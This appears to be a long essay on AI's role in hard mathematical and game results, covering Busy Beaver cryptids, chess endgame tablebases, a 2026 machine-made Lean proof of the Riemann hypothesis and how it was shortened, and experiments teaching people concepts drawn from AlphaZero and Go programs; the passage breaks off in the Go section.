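The main obstacle to finding S(6) is a group of about twenty machines that researchers call Cryptids. Whether a Cryptid stops depends on a question that is easy to state but seems beyond current mathematics. The best known is Antihydra, which mxdys picked out in June 2024. We can describe its behaviour with a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is one and a half times the one before, rounded down:

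8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, 202, 303, ...

A score starts at 0, rises by 2 for each even number and falls by 1 for each odd number. Antihydra stops if the score ever drops below 0. After the ten numbers above, the score is 11.

If even and odd numbers turned up like heads and tails, the score would rise by half a point per number on average. It has already passed a billion. Blanchard and colleagues calculate that, for random tosses, the chance of it ever falling below 0 from there would be less than one in 10^224,000,000. This is a short, persuasive reason to think Antihydra never stops, but it isn't a proof, because nobody can show that the sequence keeps behaving like coin tosses. The same difficulty arises in the Collatz conjecture, which says that repeatedly halving any positive whole number when it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd, always leads to 1. Probabilistic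 arguments can also be wrong. Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine that was certain to stop according to one random model but has been proved never to stop.

Antihydra's six-state table has 12 entries with 25 options each, so it fits in 56 bits, about as much as seven typed characters. The exact size of such a small program depends heavily on the language, but unexplained behaviour starts at very small sizes in other languages too. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists similar programs in many of them, including one of 74 bits in the lambda calculus, a language built entirely from functions.

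We can't infer from Antihydra how common such behaviour is, because mxdys found it among the machines that no automatic method had been able to decide. The same kind of reduction as before leaves about 33 billion six-state machines, and by 30 October 2026 only 1,303 of them, or roughly one in 25 million, were still undecided.

### What AI has added

Many of the undecided six-state machines behave alike, so researchers also count groups of equivalent machines. Ligocki (2025) reports 1,416 groups in November 2025. The number fell below 1,000 at the end of August 2026, to 797 a month later and to 608 by 30 October. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of the September progress to AI solvers in that month's newsletter.

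AI has also become much better at formally proving the smaller values. Blanchard and colleagues report that AI systems had proved 58% of the first 100 lemmas in the proof of S(4). In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that a Claude model had proved 258 of the proof's 260 lemmas, and that 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals. In July, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate the proof of S(5) into Lean, except for the parts on Skelet #17 and Skelet #1, which followed later that month.

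*At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that comes closer to explaining how a machine behaves. The system runs the machine, looks for repeated patterns on the tape, guesses arithmetic rules that summarise many steps, and proves the rules in Lean. It found such rules for eleven six-state machines that had no documented analysis. Each machine now has a short exact description, like Antihydra's, that lets a person follow any stretch of its run, but whether it stops is still an open arithmetic question.

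Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Radó called S(4) "entirely hopeless" in 1963, but Brady proved its value twenty years later. Brady's own prediction about S(5) was proved wrong after 34 years.

### Machines built from famous problems

Nobody designed Antihydra, but people have designed other machines to represent problems they already knew were hard. In 2016 an anonymous contributor built a 25-state machine that stops only if Goldbach's conjecture about sums of two primes is false, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 21 states in October 2026. Fourteen states are enough for Paul Erdős's conjecture that every power of 2 above 256 contains the digit 2 when written in base 3, which uses only the digits 0, 1 and 2.

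The Riemann hypothesis has a version that a machine can test one whole number at a time. In 2016 Yuri Matiyasevich, Stefan O'Rear and Scott Aaronson built a 744-state machine that stops only if the hypothesis is false, as Aaronson reported in *Three announcements*. The November 2026 proof of the hypothesis shows that the machine never stops. By then Joseph Shunia had built a 120-state machine for the same test, and Google DeepMind had built one with 95 states.

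The table for the 95-state machine takes about 1,600 bits, or 200 typed characters. Even Luke Sernau's shortened Lean proof of the hypothesis is thousands of times longer. A very short program can therefore run forever for a reason that, as far as anyone knows, needs a long proof. But someone designed this machine to encode a famous problem, so we can't conclude that most 95-state machines are like it.

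### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

A machine can also search through every proof from the axioms of ZFC and stop if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never stops, but ZFC can't prove this because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove its own consistency. If the machine has n states, then ZFC also can't prove the value of S(n), because with that value it could prove that the machine never stops by checking its first S(n) steps.

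*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, with 7,910 states. O'Rear soon reduced this to 748, and Andrew Wade reduced it to 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times, partly with the help of ChatGPT. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record is now 215 states, set by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October with a formal proof written using Claude.

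A smaller machine followed in November for New Foundations, a different set theory. According to a post by theHigherGeometer (2026), it has 192 states and stops only if that theory is inconsistent. It doesn't break the ZFC record, because ZFC can prove that New Foundations is consistent.

The 215-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZFC, so it runs forever if ZFC is consistent. Most mathematicians believe that ZFC is consistent, and a theory with stronger axioms can prove it, but ZFC itself can't prove that the machine runs forever. By contrast, nobody has shown that ZFC can't settle whether Antihydra halts, or settled the question using stronger axioms.

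The first Busy Beaver number whose value ZFC can't prove is somewhere from S(6) to S(215). Aaronson conjectures that ZFC can't prove the value of S(20), which would put the limit at programs of at most about 250 bits, or 31 bytes.

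## Endgame tablebases and correct moves without reasons

Chess endgames, like six-state machines, are small enough for exhaustive search. Hardly anyone had thought about particular six-state machines before researchers began listing them, but experts have studied endgames for centuries. We can therefore compare the best human explanations with an endgame tablebase, which is a complete list of correct moves.

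### Working backwards from checkmate

A computer builds a tablebase by retrograde analysis, which starts from finished games. Take a king and queen against a lone king. By turning or reflecting the board, we can always put the black king on one of ten squares. That leaves at most 60 squares for the white king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 37,200 arrangements. The computer lists each one twice, once for each side to move, and then marks positions in rounds:

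1. Mark 0 every position in which Black is checkmated.
2. Mark 1 every position in which White can move to a position marked 0.
3. Mark 2 every position in which Black has a legal move, but every such move leads to a position marked 1.
4. Continue in the same way with 3, 4 and so on, until a round adds no new marks.

The mark is the number of single moves until mate, and positions without a mark are draws. Here is one example from each of the first four rounds, with columns lettered a to h and rows numbered from White's side:

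| Mark | White king | White queen | Black king | To move | Reason for the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| 1 | c6 | h7 | d8 | White | Queen to d7 gives mate |
| 2 | c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | The king can go only to b8 or d8, and both allow mate |
| 3 | c5 | h7 | c8 | White | King to c6 reaches the position above |

For this ending, the process stops once it has found the longest wins, which take White ten moves. In larger endings, captures and pawn promotions lead to other endings, so the computer has to solve those first.

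In *How God plays chess*, Friedel (2018) recounts how the computer scientist Ken Thompson did this for queen against rook in the early 1980s. A mainframe at Bell Labs took half a day to process 1.9 million positions. The side with the queen wins about nine in ten of them, and needs at most 31 moves to checkmate or win the rook.

Checking a finished table is routine because each entry must agree with the entries one move away. Hurd (2005), in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases*, went further by running the marking procedure inside a theorem prover, so the results are formal theorems about chess.

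### Seven pieces and eight

Tables now cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post by revoof on the chess site Lichess, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free set, finished in 2018. It covers about 424 trillion seven-piece positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes. An earlier set from Moscow State University, which also gave the exact distance to mate, took up 140 terabytes. In 2012 it revealed a forced mate in 549 moves, still the longest known with seven pieces. Such a win may not be achievable in a real game, because either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

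There are about 38,000 trillion positions with eight pieces, and a full set of tables might need two petabytes. Lichess' *Op1*, a post from February 2026, describes a partial set of 63 tebibytes by Marc Bourzutschky and Niklas Fiekas. It covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same column. Neither pawn can promote until someone captures a piece, so moves without captures lead only to other positions of this kind, and captures lead to the seven-piece tables. These positions are 1.3% of the total but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. One such position arose in the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts needed about thirty years to establish that only one move would have drawn, and anyone can now look it up. Lichess says full eight-piece tables are "not on the horizon".

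### Between the table and the search

The tables are highly compressible but probably have great logical depth, so seven-piece chess has two complete descriptions, neither of which a player can use at the board. One is a short program that takes months to run, and the other is the tables themselves, which give instant answers but fill 18 terabytes.

Donald Michie, an AI researcher who worked on chess endgames for many years, used the term *human window* for the methods in between, which need little enough memory and little enough calculation for a person to carry them out. Ivan Bratko and Michie wrote programs of this kind, which try a list of goals in order and look only a few moves ahead. Bratko's advice for king and rook against king has five goals:

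1. Give mate within two moves.
2. Failing that, use the rook to shrink the area open to the enemy king.
3. Failing that, bring your own king closer.
4. Failing that, make a waiting move that gives up none of these gains.
5. Failing that, place the rook so that it separates the two kings.

A beginner can learn this method in a few minutes. It doesn't always lead to the quickest win, which never takes more than 16 moves, but it provides a reason for each move.

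No theorem determines which other endings have such a description. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for a version of chess on an n-by-n board, the time needed to find perfect play grows exponentially with n. But their proof requires the number of pieces to grow with the board. With only seven pieces, the number of positions grows roughly as n^14, so retrograde analysis doesn't take exponential time. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude simple rules for any ending in the tables.

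### Endings that people have learned

Several strong players at first failed to win with queen against rook. Walter Browne, a former US champion, couldn't beat Thompson's table, and Karpov and Kasparov failed in a hurried attempt in a press room. Friedel also reports that Peter Leko, then 14, failed one day, worked out a strategy in bed in the dark, and won with flawless play the next morning. Friedel doesn't describe the strategy, but it must have been compact enough to work out without a board.

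The endgame of two bishops against a knight took much longer to understand. Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz wrote in 1851 that the side with the knight could draw by putting it diagonally next to a corner square, with the king beside it. Most experts believed them until 1983, when Thompson's table showed that the bishops win from all but a few kinds of position. The longest wins take 66 moves to mate or to capture the knight.

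The endgame specialist John Roycroft, who had suggested the computation, divided one of the longest wins into five phases. In the first three, White frees a trapped piece, drives the enemy king from the centre, and breaks up the Kling and Horwitz position. The fourth phase lasts more than 20 moves and appears in no textbook, and Roycroft wrote of its "excruciating slowness and mystery". In the fifth, White hunts down the knight.

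He then played the ending against the table, first after studying with very little access to it and later after unlimited access. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, conclude that he could master the ending only partly. In an earlier test, with rook against knight, he had played every move perfectly.

One of Roycroft's examples shows how hard it can be to explain even a single move. In a 1978 game, David Bronstein, who had the bishops, moved his king to c5 instead of c4. According to the table, this lengthened his quickest win from 35 moves to 45, and the game ended in a draw. Roycroft challenged his readers to say why c4 was better.

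Even so, a player doesn't need to know the reason for every move. At a tournament in Linares in 1992, Jan Timman adjourned a game against Jonathan Speelman that could lead to this ending. He prepared from published computer analysis and won, as *A Database as a Second* recounts. John Nunn, a grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, later wrote three books based on tablebases, covering rook endings, endings with bishops and knights, and endings without pawns. People can learn a good deal from the tables, although the explanations fill whole books.

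### Endings that resisted explanation

The endgame of queen against two bishops proved even harder. Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and analysts a perfectly played 71-move win, the longest possible, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and they asked not to be named.

One found the play very hard to understand and saw no special phases. Another divided it into three phases of 10, 33 and 28 moves, and compared the queen to a sheepdog driving sheep into a pen. The third recognised familiar pins and squeezes throughout, but put the breaks between phases at moves 5, 24 and 60. He wondered whether the phases were "really there", since the best players can hardly foresee a tenth of such a line. He could find no pattern telling a player which manoeuvre to use when, and suspected that none existed.

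Three replies about one line of play can't establish that. Still, the respondents divided the same 71 moves so differently that the phases may have come partly from the respondents themselves. The third respondent thought the most useful lesson was a much simpler one, that the queen wins unless the bishops reach one known defensive position, so a player knows what to prevent.

The chess writer Tim Krabbé compared playing through some long six-piece wins to learning the meaning of life, "but it's in Estonian". He said a grandmaster understands the moves no better than a beginner does.

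Some of this strangeness comes from insisting on the quickest win. The third respondent pointed out that players need only an organised procedure that works, not the shortest solution. A slower win might be much easier to explain. "Shortest" also has several meanings, and the best move in a table that counts moves to mate sometimes differs from the best move in one that counts moves to the next winning capture. But in one ending with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, a single king move starts a 72-move win and every other move draws. Why only that move wins is a question about the position, whichever count the table uses.

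### Rules found by machine

A program might extract rules that people can't see. In a paper that Michie and Hayes-Michie attach to their report, Stephen Muggleton describes several attempts to do this. Ross Quinlan's algorithm produced decision trees, which use a series of yes-or-no questions to classify endgame positions as won, drawn or lost. The trees were correct for every position and ran up to a hundred times faster than the usual methods, but chess experts found them completely incomprehensible. So a quick, exact description is not enough for understanding if its questions don't correspond to anything a player thinks about.

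Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett solved this problem by having an expert divide the task into small parts before the program learned each one. The rules were readable, but the expert had to do the hard part, supplying the structure.

Muggleton tried to derive the structure from examples. He gave his program six sequences of play based on Roycroft's account of two bishops against a knight, described with four yes-or-no features and four kinds of move. The program produced a five-state strategy that covers only the first phase, in which White takes up to 12 moves to free a trapped bishop.

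Another of his programs could propose new concepts. Given two examples of illegal positions with the kings diagonally next to each other, it proposed a relation between the kings' rows, and the user named it "adjacent". Asking a person to name each concept helps keep the rules readable, but every player already had this concept.

### Smaller tables and fallible networks

Compressing the tables has not produced anything like a rule. The four- to seven-piece sets all use about a third of a bit per position, because similar positions often have the same result. Compression therefore reduces their size by a roughly constant factor, and the tables still grow with each added piece.

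*Compressed Game Solving* (2024) reports doing better with finite automata, simple machines that read a description of a position symbol by symbol and then answer yes or no. The space they need grows more slowly than the number of positions. If it grew as the square root, for example, a trillion positions would need space on the order of a million. Most sets of positions are incompressible, so this can't work for arbitrary sets, but sets such as "the first player wins within 20 moves" have structure. *Endgame Analysis of Dou Shou Qi* (2016), about a Chinese board game, uses a decision tree that is based on features of the position and also takes less space than the full table.

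Neural networks give quick answers that are sometimes wrong. The chess program Stockfish searches ahead and judges positions with a small network trained to predict the outcome of a deeper search. *Chess AI* (2021) therefore describes the network as a "search depth multiplier". With such a network, a program plays almost as well without tablebases. In a test posted in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, Stockfish without them scored 49.8% over 50,000 fast games against a copy that had the six-piece tables.

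In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind removed the search altogether. They trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games. It sometimes failed to finish won games because, when many moves looked almost certain to win, it could switch between plans without making progress. The researchers let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. A player using a table that listed only wins, draws and losses would have the same problem.

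A network of that size fits in about a gigabyte, so it is a description of good chess that is far smaller than the tables and needs no search. But it isn't exact, and nobody can read it as a set of reasons.

### Games with a known result

Some whole games now have a proved result. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues showed that checkers is a draw with perfect play, and *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) credits them with a perfect strategy that a computer can follow. They combined endgame tables with a search forward from the opening position. The search could skip most positions, because proving a draw requires only one good reply to each move the opponent might make. So we know how to play perfectly from the start, but not from every position that could follow a mistake.

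Othello is far larger, with about 10^28 possible positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proves by computer that it is also a draw and gives one perfect game. If an opponent departs from that game at any point, his software is guaranteed at least a draw. No one has given a reason, apart from the search, why these two games are draws.

The game of Hex shows what such a reason could look like. Two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and exactly one of them always succeeds. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if playing second, since an extra stone is never a disadvantage. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the first player has a winning strategy. John Nash found this argument in the 1940s. It works on a board of any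 size, but it doesn't identify the winning moves.

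## The machine-made proofs of 2026 and how far they have been shortened

Mathematicians have had the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis only since 20 November 2026, whereas chess players have had about forty years to look for the reasons behind the results in endgame tables. A rewritten version of the proof from 25 November is more than 150 times shorter, but nobody has yet given a readable explanation of the hardest step.

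### A day of checking

Alpöge's code proves five theorems, which cover the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of similar functions. He guided Claude for months but admits, in a remark McBurnett quotes, that it "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Other people confirmed the result within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By that evening, two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof.

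The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after working through four questions that Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before its release. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of formal mathematics, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same raw proof. Two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. The checkers then worked on an exported copy with no runnable code, in case the original files hid something malicious.

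Alpöge's proof was right, though hardly anyone could read it. On the day of its release, Ravi Vakil at Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, which was written without AI and meant for people to read, but turned out to be wrong. One expert had been reading it for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note that several people, using AI models, had found problems. About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. According to McBurnett, they found 293 statements that were false as printed and one step that was equivalent to the hypothesis itself.

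### From 17 million lines to 76,000

*News from the front lines of AI disruption* (Dehaye, 2026) tracks the proof's length during its first week. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) gives the size of the compact edition Luke Sernau posted on 25 November.

| Version | Date of count | Lines, including comments and blanks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 20 November | 17,507,967 |
| Original after community trimming | 26 November | 13,737,791 |
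| Sernau's readable edition | 25 November | 477,927 (about 300,000 of code) |
| Sernau's compact edition | 25 November | About 113,000 (about 76,000 of code) |
| Readable edition after further changes | 27 November | 480,238 |

Counts of the original vary slightly. The one in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* is 17,374,215.

According to Jay, volunteers found that removing all the code the final theorems never use would shorten the proof by only about 8%, and their trimmed version never compiled. They also found that the final argument takes up just 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including a lot of established mathematics that nobody had added to Mathlib. The proof is 17 million lines long partly because of these gaps. If Mathlib had already contained this material, the proof would have been much shorter, but no easier for someone who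 had never studied that mathematics.

Sernau and Claude got further by replacing defined terms with their definitions, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. If one file proves a fact about even numbers and another proves the same fact about numbers divisible by 2, the repetition becomes obvious once both terms are spelled out. Sernau could then simplify across files and pack the result into new definitions. Some parts needed new arguments, which let him drop, for instance, everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, a question about number systems built from roots of unity. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions and advice.

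Rubinstein confirmed on 26 November that the compact edition proves the same five theorems, and six checkers accepted it. It builds in one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine, compared with 21 hours on a powerful server for the original.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests that a proof's size, relative to a shared library, is one measure of how easy it is to understand. He thinks an AI can make a proof harder to follow by failing to introduce definitions that would remove repetition. This fits what Sernau found in the original, but the measure has limits, since the edition Sernau wrote for readers has about four times as much code as the one he wrote to be short.

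After 25 November, progress slowed. Dehaye found that more than 2,000 further changes had left the readable edition at about 480,000 lines. The number of definitions and theorems that the final result depends on had fallen by only 1.5%. He thinks small changes no longer help but a bigger one might.

That plateau had lasted only two days, and shortening the original proof had looked just as hopeless right before Sernau's version appeared. Jay quotes an online commenter who had written 35,000 lines, about 70% of his own proof, when Sernau posted his. The commenter's full proof might have needed about 50,000 lines. Sernau's 76,000 lines, like Alpöge's 17 million, are only an upper bound on the length of the shortest proof.

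Estimates in pages are much less reliable. Jay scales down Alpöge's joke figure of 250,000 pages for his unpublished text, and calculates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With the reported 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. Both results assume that prose shrinks in proportion to code, which is doubtful because the compact edition fits more reasoning into each line.

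### What people can explain so far

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which is closely related to the primes. The hypothesis is that this function is zero only at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into one hard estimate and two familiar steps. The estimate is about sums over primes such as

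G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y

Here n runs over the whole numbers up to y, and γ is about 0.577. Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of the prime p, and 0 otherwise. If the hypothesis is true, G(y) is always within about 0.046√y of 1.838. For y = 10, this bound is about 0.15, and the actual difference is 0.02. For y = 1,000,000, the bound is about 46.

The proof starts by showing something weaker, that certain combinations of these sums stay below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like. It needs this bound only for x between Y and Y^(3/2), for some values of Y as large as we like, and needs no lower bound.

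Analysis then rules out zeros with a real part above 1/2. A zero with real part 0.6, for example, would add a wave to G(y) whose height grows like y^0.6. At y = 10^20 that is 100 times as large as y^0.5, and the ratio keeps growing, so the wave would eventually break the upper bound. Zeros off the line where the real part is 1/2 come in pairs, one on each side, so ruling out those on the right also rules out those on the left.

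Number theorists can therefore explain why the estimate implies the hypothesis, but they don't yet have a readable explanation of why the estimate holds. The proof of the estimate uses a chain of about √x theta lifts, each of which turns one highly symmetric function into another on a different space. For x = 1,000,000, that would be about 1,000 lifts. The proof also relies on several other large theories. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

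The same step causes difficulty in Rubinstein's guide. He wrote it with three AI systems, and it grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 a day later. It works out only the simplest case of the construction in full, and the general case depends on the thirteen statements it leaves unproved. McBurnett lists two shorter texts that followed: Rubinstein's 45-page outline of Sernau's version and a 73-page account that Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft. Adriazola states exactly which steps he takes on trust. These page counts don't show that the explanation is getting shorter, because each text leaves out different things.

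Dehaye, who used to work on the zeta function, still doesn't find the shortened proof elegant. At one point it relies on a positive number without computing its value. Lean's check requires only a proof that the number is positive, but a mathematician may want to know what the number is and why it appears.

Many mathematicians want to learn the argument. On 1 December, hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

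### Tao's stages

Three months before Alpöge's release, Terence Tao warned that people might soon have a verified proof of a major result that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, divides work on a problem into five stages:

1. *Generation*: someone finds a proof.
2. *Verification*: someone confirms that it is correct.
3. *Exposition*: someone writes it so that others can follow it.
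4. *Digestion and acceptance*: other mathematicians absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. *Canonicalization*: the result enters textbooks in its natural generality, with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao thinks the last stage is the slowest and most valuable. When proofs were scarce, a mathematician who solved a hard problem usually made progress on the other stages too, so counting solved problems was a reasonable way to judge the field. AI speeds up the first two stages the most, and Tao expects correct proofs to pile up faster than people can explain or absorb them.

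The Riemann proof passed the first two stages in a day, and the guides are an unfinished attempt at the third. On the day the proof was released, Tao (2026) ranked it and two other new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The most digested was a proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop infinite values in finite time. That proof has a readable text and a Lean version. Next came a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, with a readable but incomplete account. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

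Other results from 2026 are at different stages. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The technology site The Decoder reported that month that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof, so an AI proof can be readable.

In October OpenAI released 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Torres notes that in mid-November many of these had not yet been tested for whether their Lean code proves the intended theorem without exploiting a bug. McBurnett checked the formal proofs for internal consistency and says he didn't understand any of them.

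A theorem's Lean proof can also differ from its readable one. In October, Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues examined an earlier Navier–Stokes result from OpenAI, which came with both kinds of proof. They showed, in a paper that Torres summarises, that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so checking the first in Lean doesn't establish whether the second is correct. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but anyone who writes one now will face it. Readers of a guide to the Riemann proof will know that the theorem is true, but that doesn't show that the guide's reasoning is right.

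### How AI proves Euclid's theorems

AI and human proofs are hard to compare at the frontier of mathematics because few theorems there have both. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore used the 465 propositions of Euclid's *Elements*. Claude Opus 4.6 proved all of them three times, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each proved them all once. For each proposition, a model received only the statement and the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions it could cite. The researchers then compared the model's citations with those in Thomas Heath's English translation.

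They measured overlap by dividing the number of sources two proofs share by the number of distinct sources they cite between them. If one proof cites A, B and C and the other cites B, C and D, the overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. The average was 0.68 between two Opus runs and 0.37 between an Opus run and Heath. One would expect two runs of the same model to agree, but comparisons between different models showed the same overall pattern.

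| | Heath | Opus 4.6 | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per proof | 314 | 568 | 702 | 375 |
| Citations in all | 1,889 | About 3,575 | Over 4,900 | Over 4,900 |
| Proofs by a different route | – | 27% | 7% | 35% |

About 40% of the AI citations were to definitions, axioms and other foundations, compared with 13% of Heath's. Where a person would cite a familiar theorem, the models tend to go back to the foundations beneath it, which Li and colleagues call building "from the ground up". Roughly half of the models' extra citations were to results that Heath's proof already depended on indirectly. Opus took a different route from Heath for 69% of his longest proofs and 10% of his shortest.

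Part of the difference comes from convention, since Heath often leaves an axiom unstated where a model cites it. The study also measured citations, not how well people understood the proofs. Still, it suggests one way AI proofs get long without containing deeper ideas. Length is also a poor guide to how familiar an argument will seem, since GPT-6 wrote the shortest AI proofs but departed from Heath's route most often.

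### Whether AI will do the explaining too

Tao says AI models write up proofs with nearly perfect grammar, but often spend pages on trivial points and hurry past the new idea, or even obscure it. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. A human author who struggles with a step usually leaves signs of it, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn from these where to slow down. As a young man, Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's papers, and he says this taught him how Bourgain thought.

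Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT are more hopeful. In an essay that McBurnett discusses, they imagine AI agents distilling a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can use, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, but notes that he held these views before then. McBurnett agrees with the essay, and points out that AI did much of the drafting, cross-checking and formalising in all the efforts to explain the Riemann proof.

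So far AI has been much better at shortening that proof than at explaining it. Claude wrote all of Sernau's version, including a reading guide, but Sernau warned when he posted it that no mathematician had read it through. The guides that AI helped write still leave the hard estimate unproved or take steps on trust. They all appeared within ten days of the release, so they are weak evidence about what AI will be able to do in a year. Tao's doubts about the last two stages would remain even if AI wrote better, because other mathematicians still have to take up a result and agree on its right proof, and he doesn't think authors and their tools can do that for them.

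## Experiments in teaching people what machines found

Readers can be satisfied with a guide to a machine's proof without becoming able to do any new mathematics. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes a stricter test of an explanation, based on whether scientists who learn from an AI can then solve problems or design experiments they couldn't before. Donald Michie set a similar standard in 1988, when he called a machine learner ultra-strong if it taught people to do better than they would by studying the same examples alone. Researchers have mostly run such tests on games, because a strong program can grade every move a person makes.

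### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero for ideas that people lack and tried to teach those ideas to four of the world's top grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

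AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into long lists of numbers, called activations. A separate search looks ahead and finds a best line of play and some worse ones. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each activation. To score a position, they multiplied each activation by its weight and added up the results. They used a computer to look for weights, mostly zeros, that gave positions on the best line higher scores than positions on the worse lines.

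Suppose a toy network has three activations. Two positions on the best line give (2, 7, 1) and (3, 8, 2), and two on a worse line give (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 3). The weights (0, 1, 0) separate the two lines, because the best line scores 7 and 8 and the worse line scores 1 and 2. Whatever the second activation responds to might be the reason for the better plan.

Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if it passed two filters:

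- *Teachability.* Another AI, which didn't know the concept, had to get better at playing such positions after seeing examples.
- *Novelty.* The concept had to contain information found in the activations from AlphaZero's own games but missing from those for human games.

The first filter removed 97.6% of the concepts and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, according to an earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. At those rates, fewer than 18 of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

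In one example, most players would capture with a rook to continue White's attack on the black king. AlphaZero instead moves the queen to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. This eases the attack and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues found such concepts hard to name without oversimplifying them, so the grandmasters learned from examples. They first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves, and finally tried new puzzles.

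Each grandmaster saw between 36 and 48 puzzles in all. The percentages fit phases of 12 puzzles for three of the players and 16 for the fourth:

| Grandmaster | Score before | Score after | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 puzzles |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 puzzles |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 puzzles |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 puzzle |

Together the grandmasters would have gone from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. If the two sets of puzzles were equally hard, a difference this large would arise by chance only a few times in a hundred. But the study had no untaught group for comparison. The later puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to expect quiet, surprising moves.

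Schut and colleagues call this a small-scale study and describe a concept that the teaching failed to convey. Still, the study is good evidence that some of a superhuman program's knowledge is teachable, even to people who already know more chess than almost anyone. We can't tell from it how much is teachable, because nobody tried to teach people the concepts that failed the first filter. Many of these may have been meaningless combinations of activations, but others may have been useful ideas that the second AI couldn't learn from examples.

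### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Go offers a much larger sample. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, and similar programs became freely available the next year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game.

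They compared each move with the choice of KataGo, another superhuman program. If KataGo's move would win 52% of the time and the player's move 49%, the player's score is 100 minus 3, or 97. Measured this way, the quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply.

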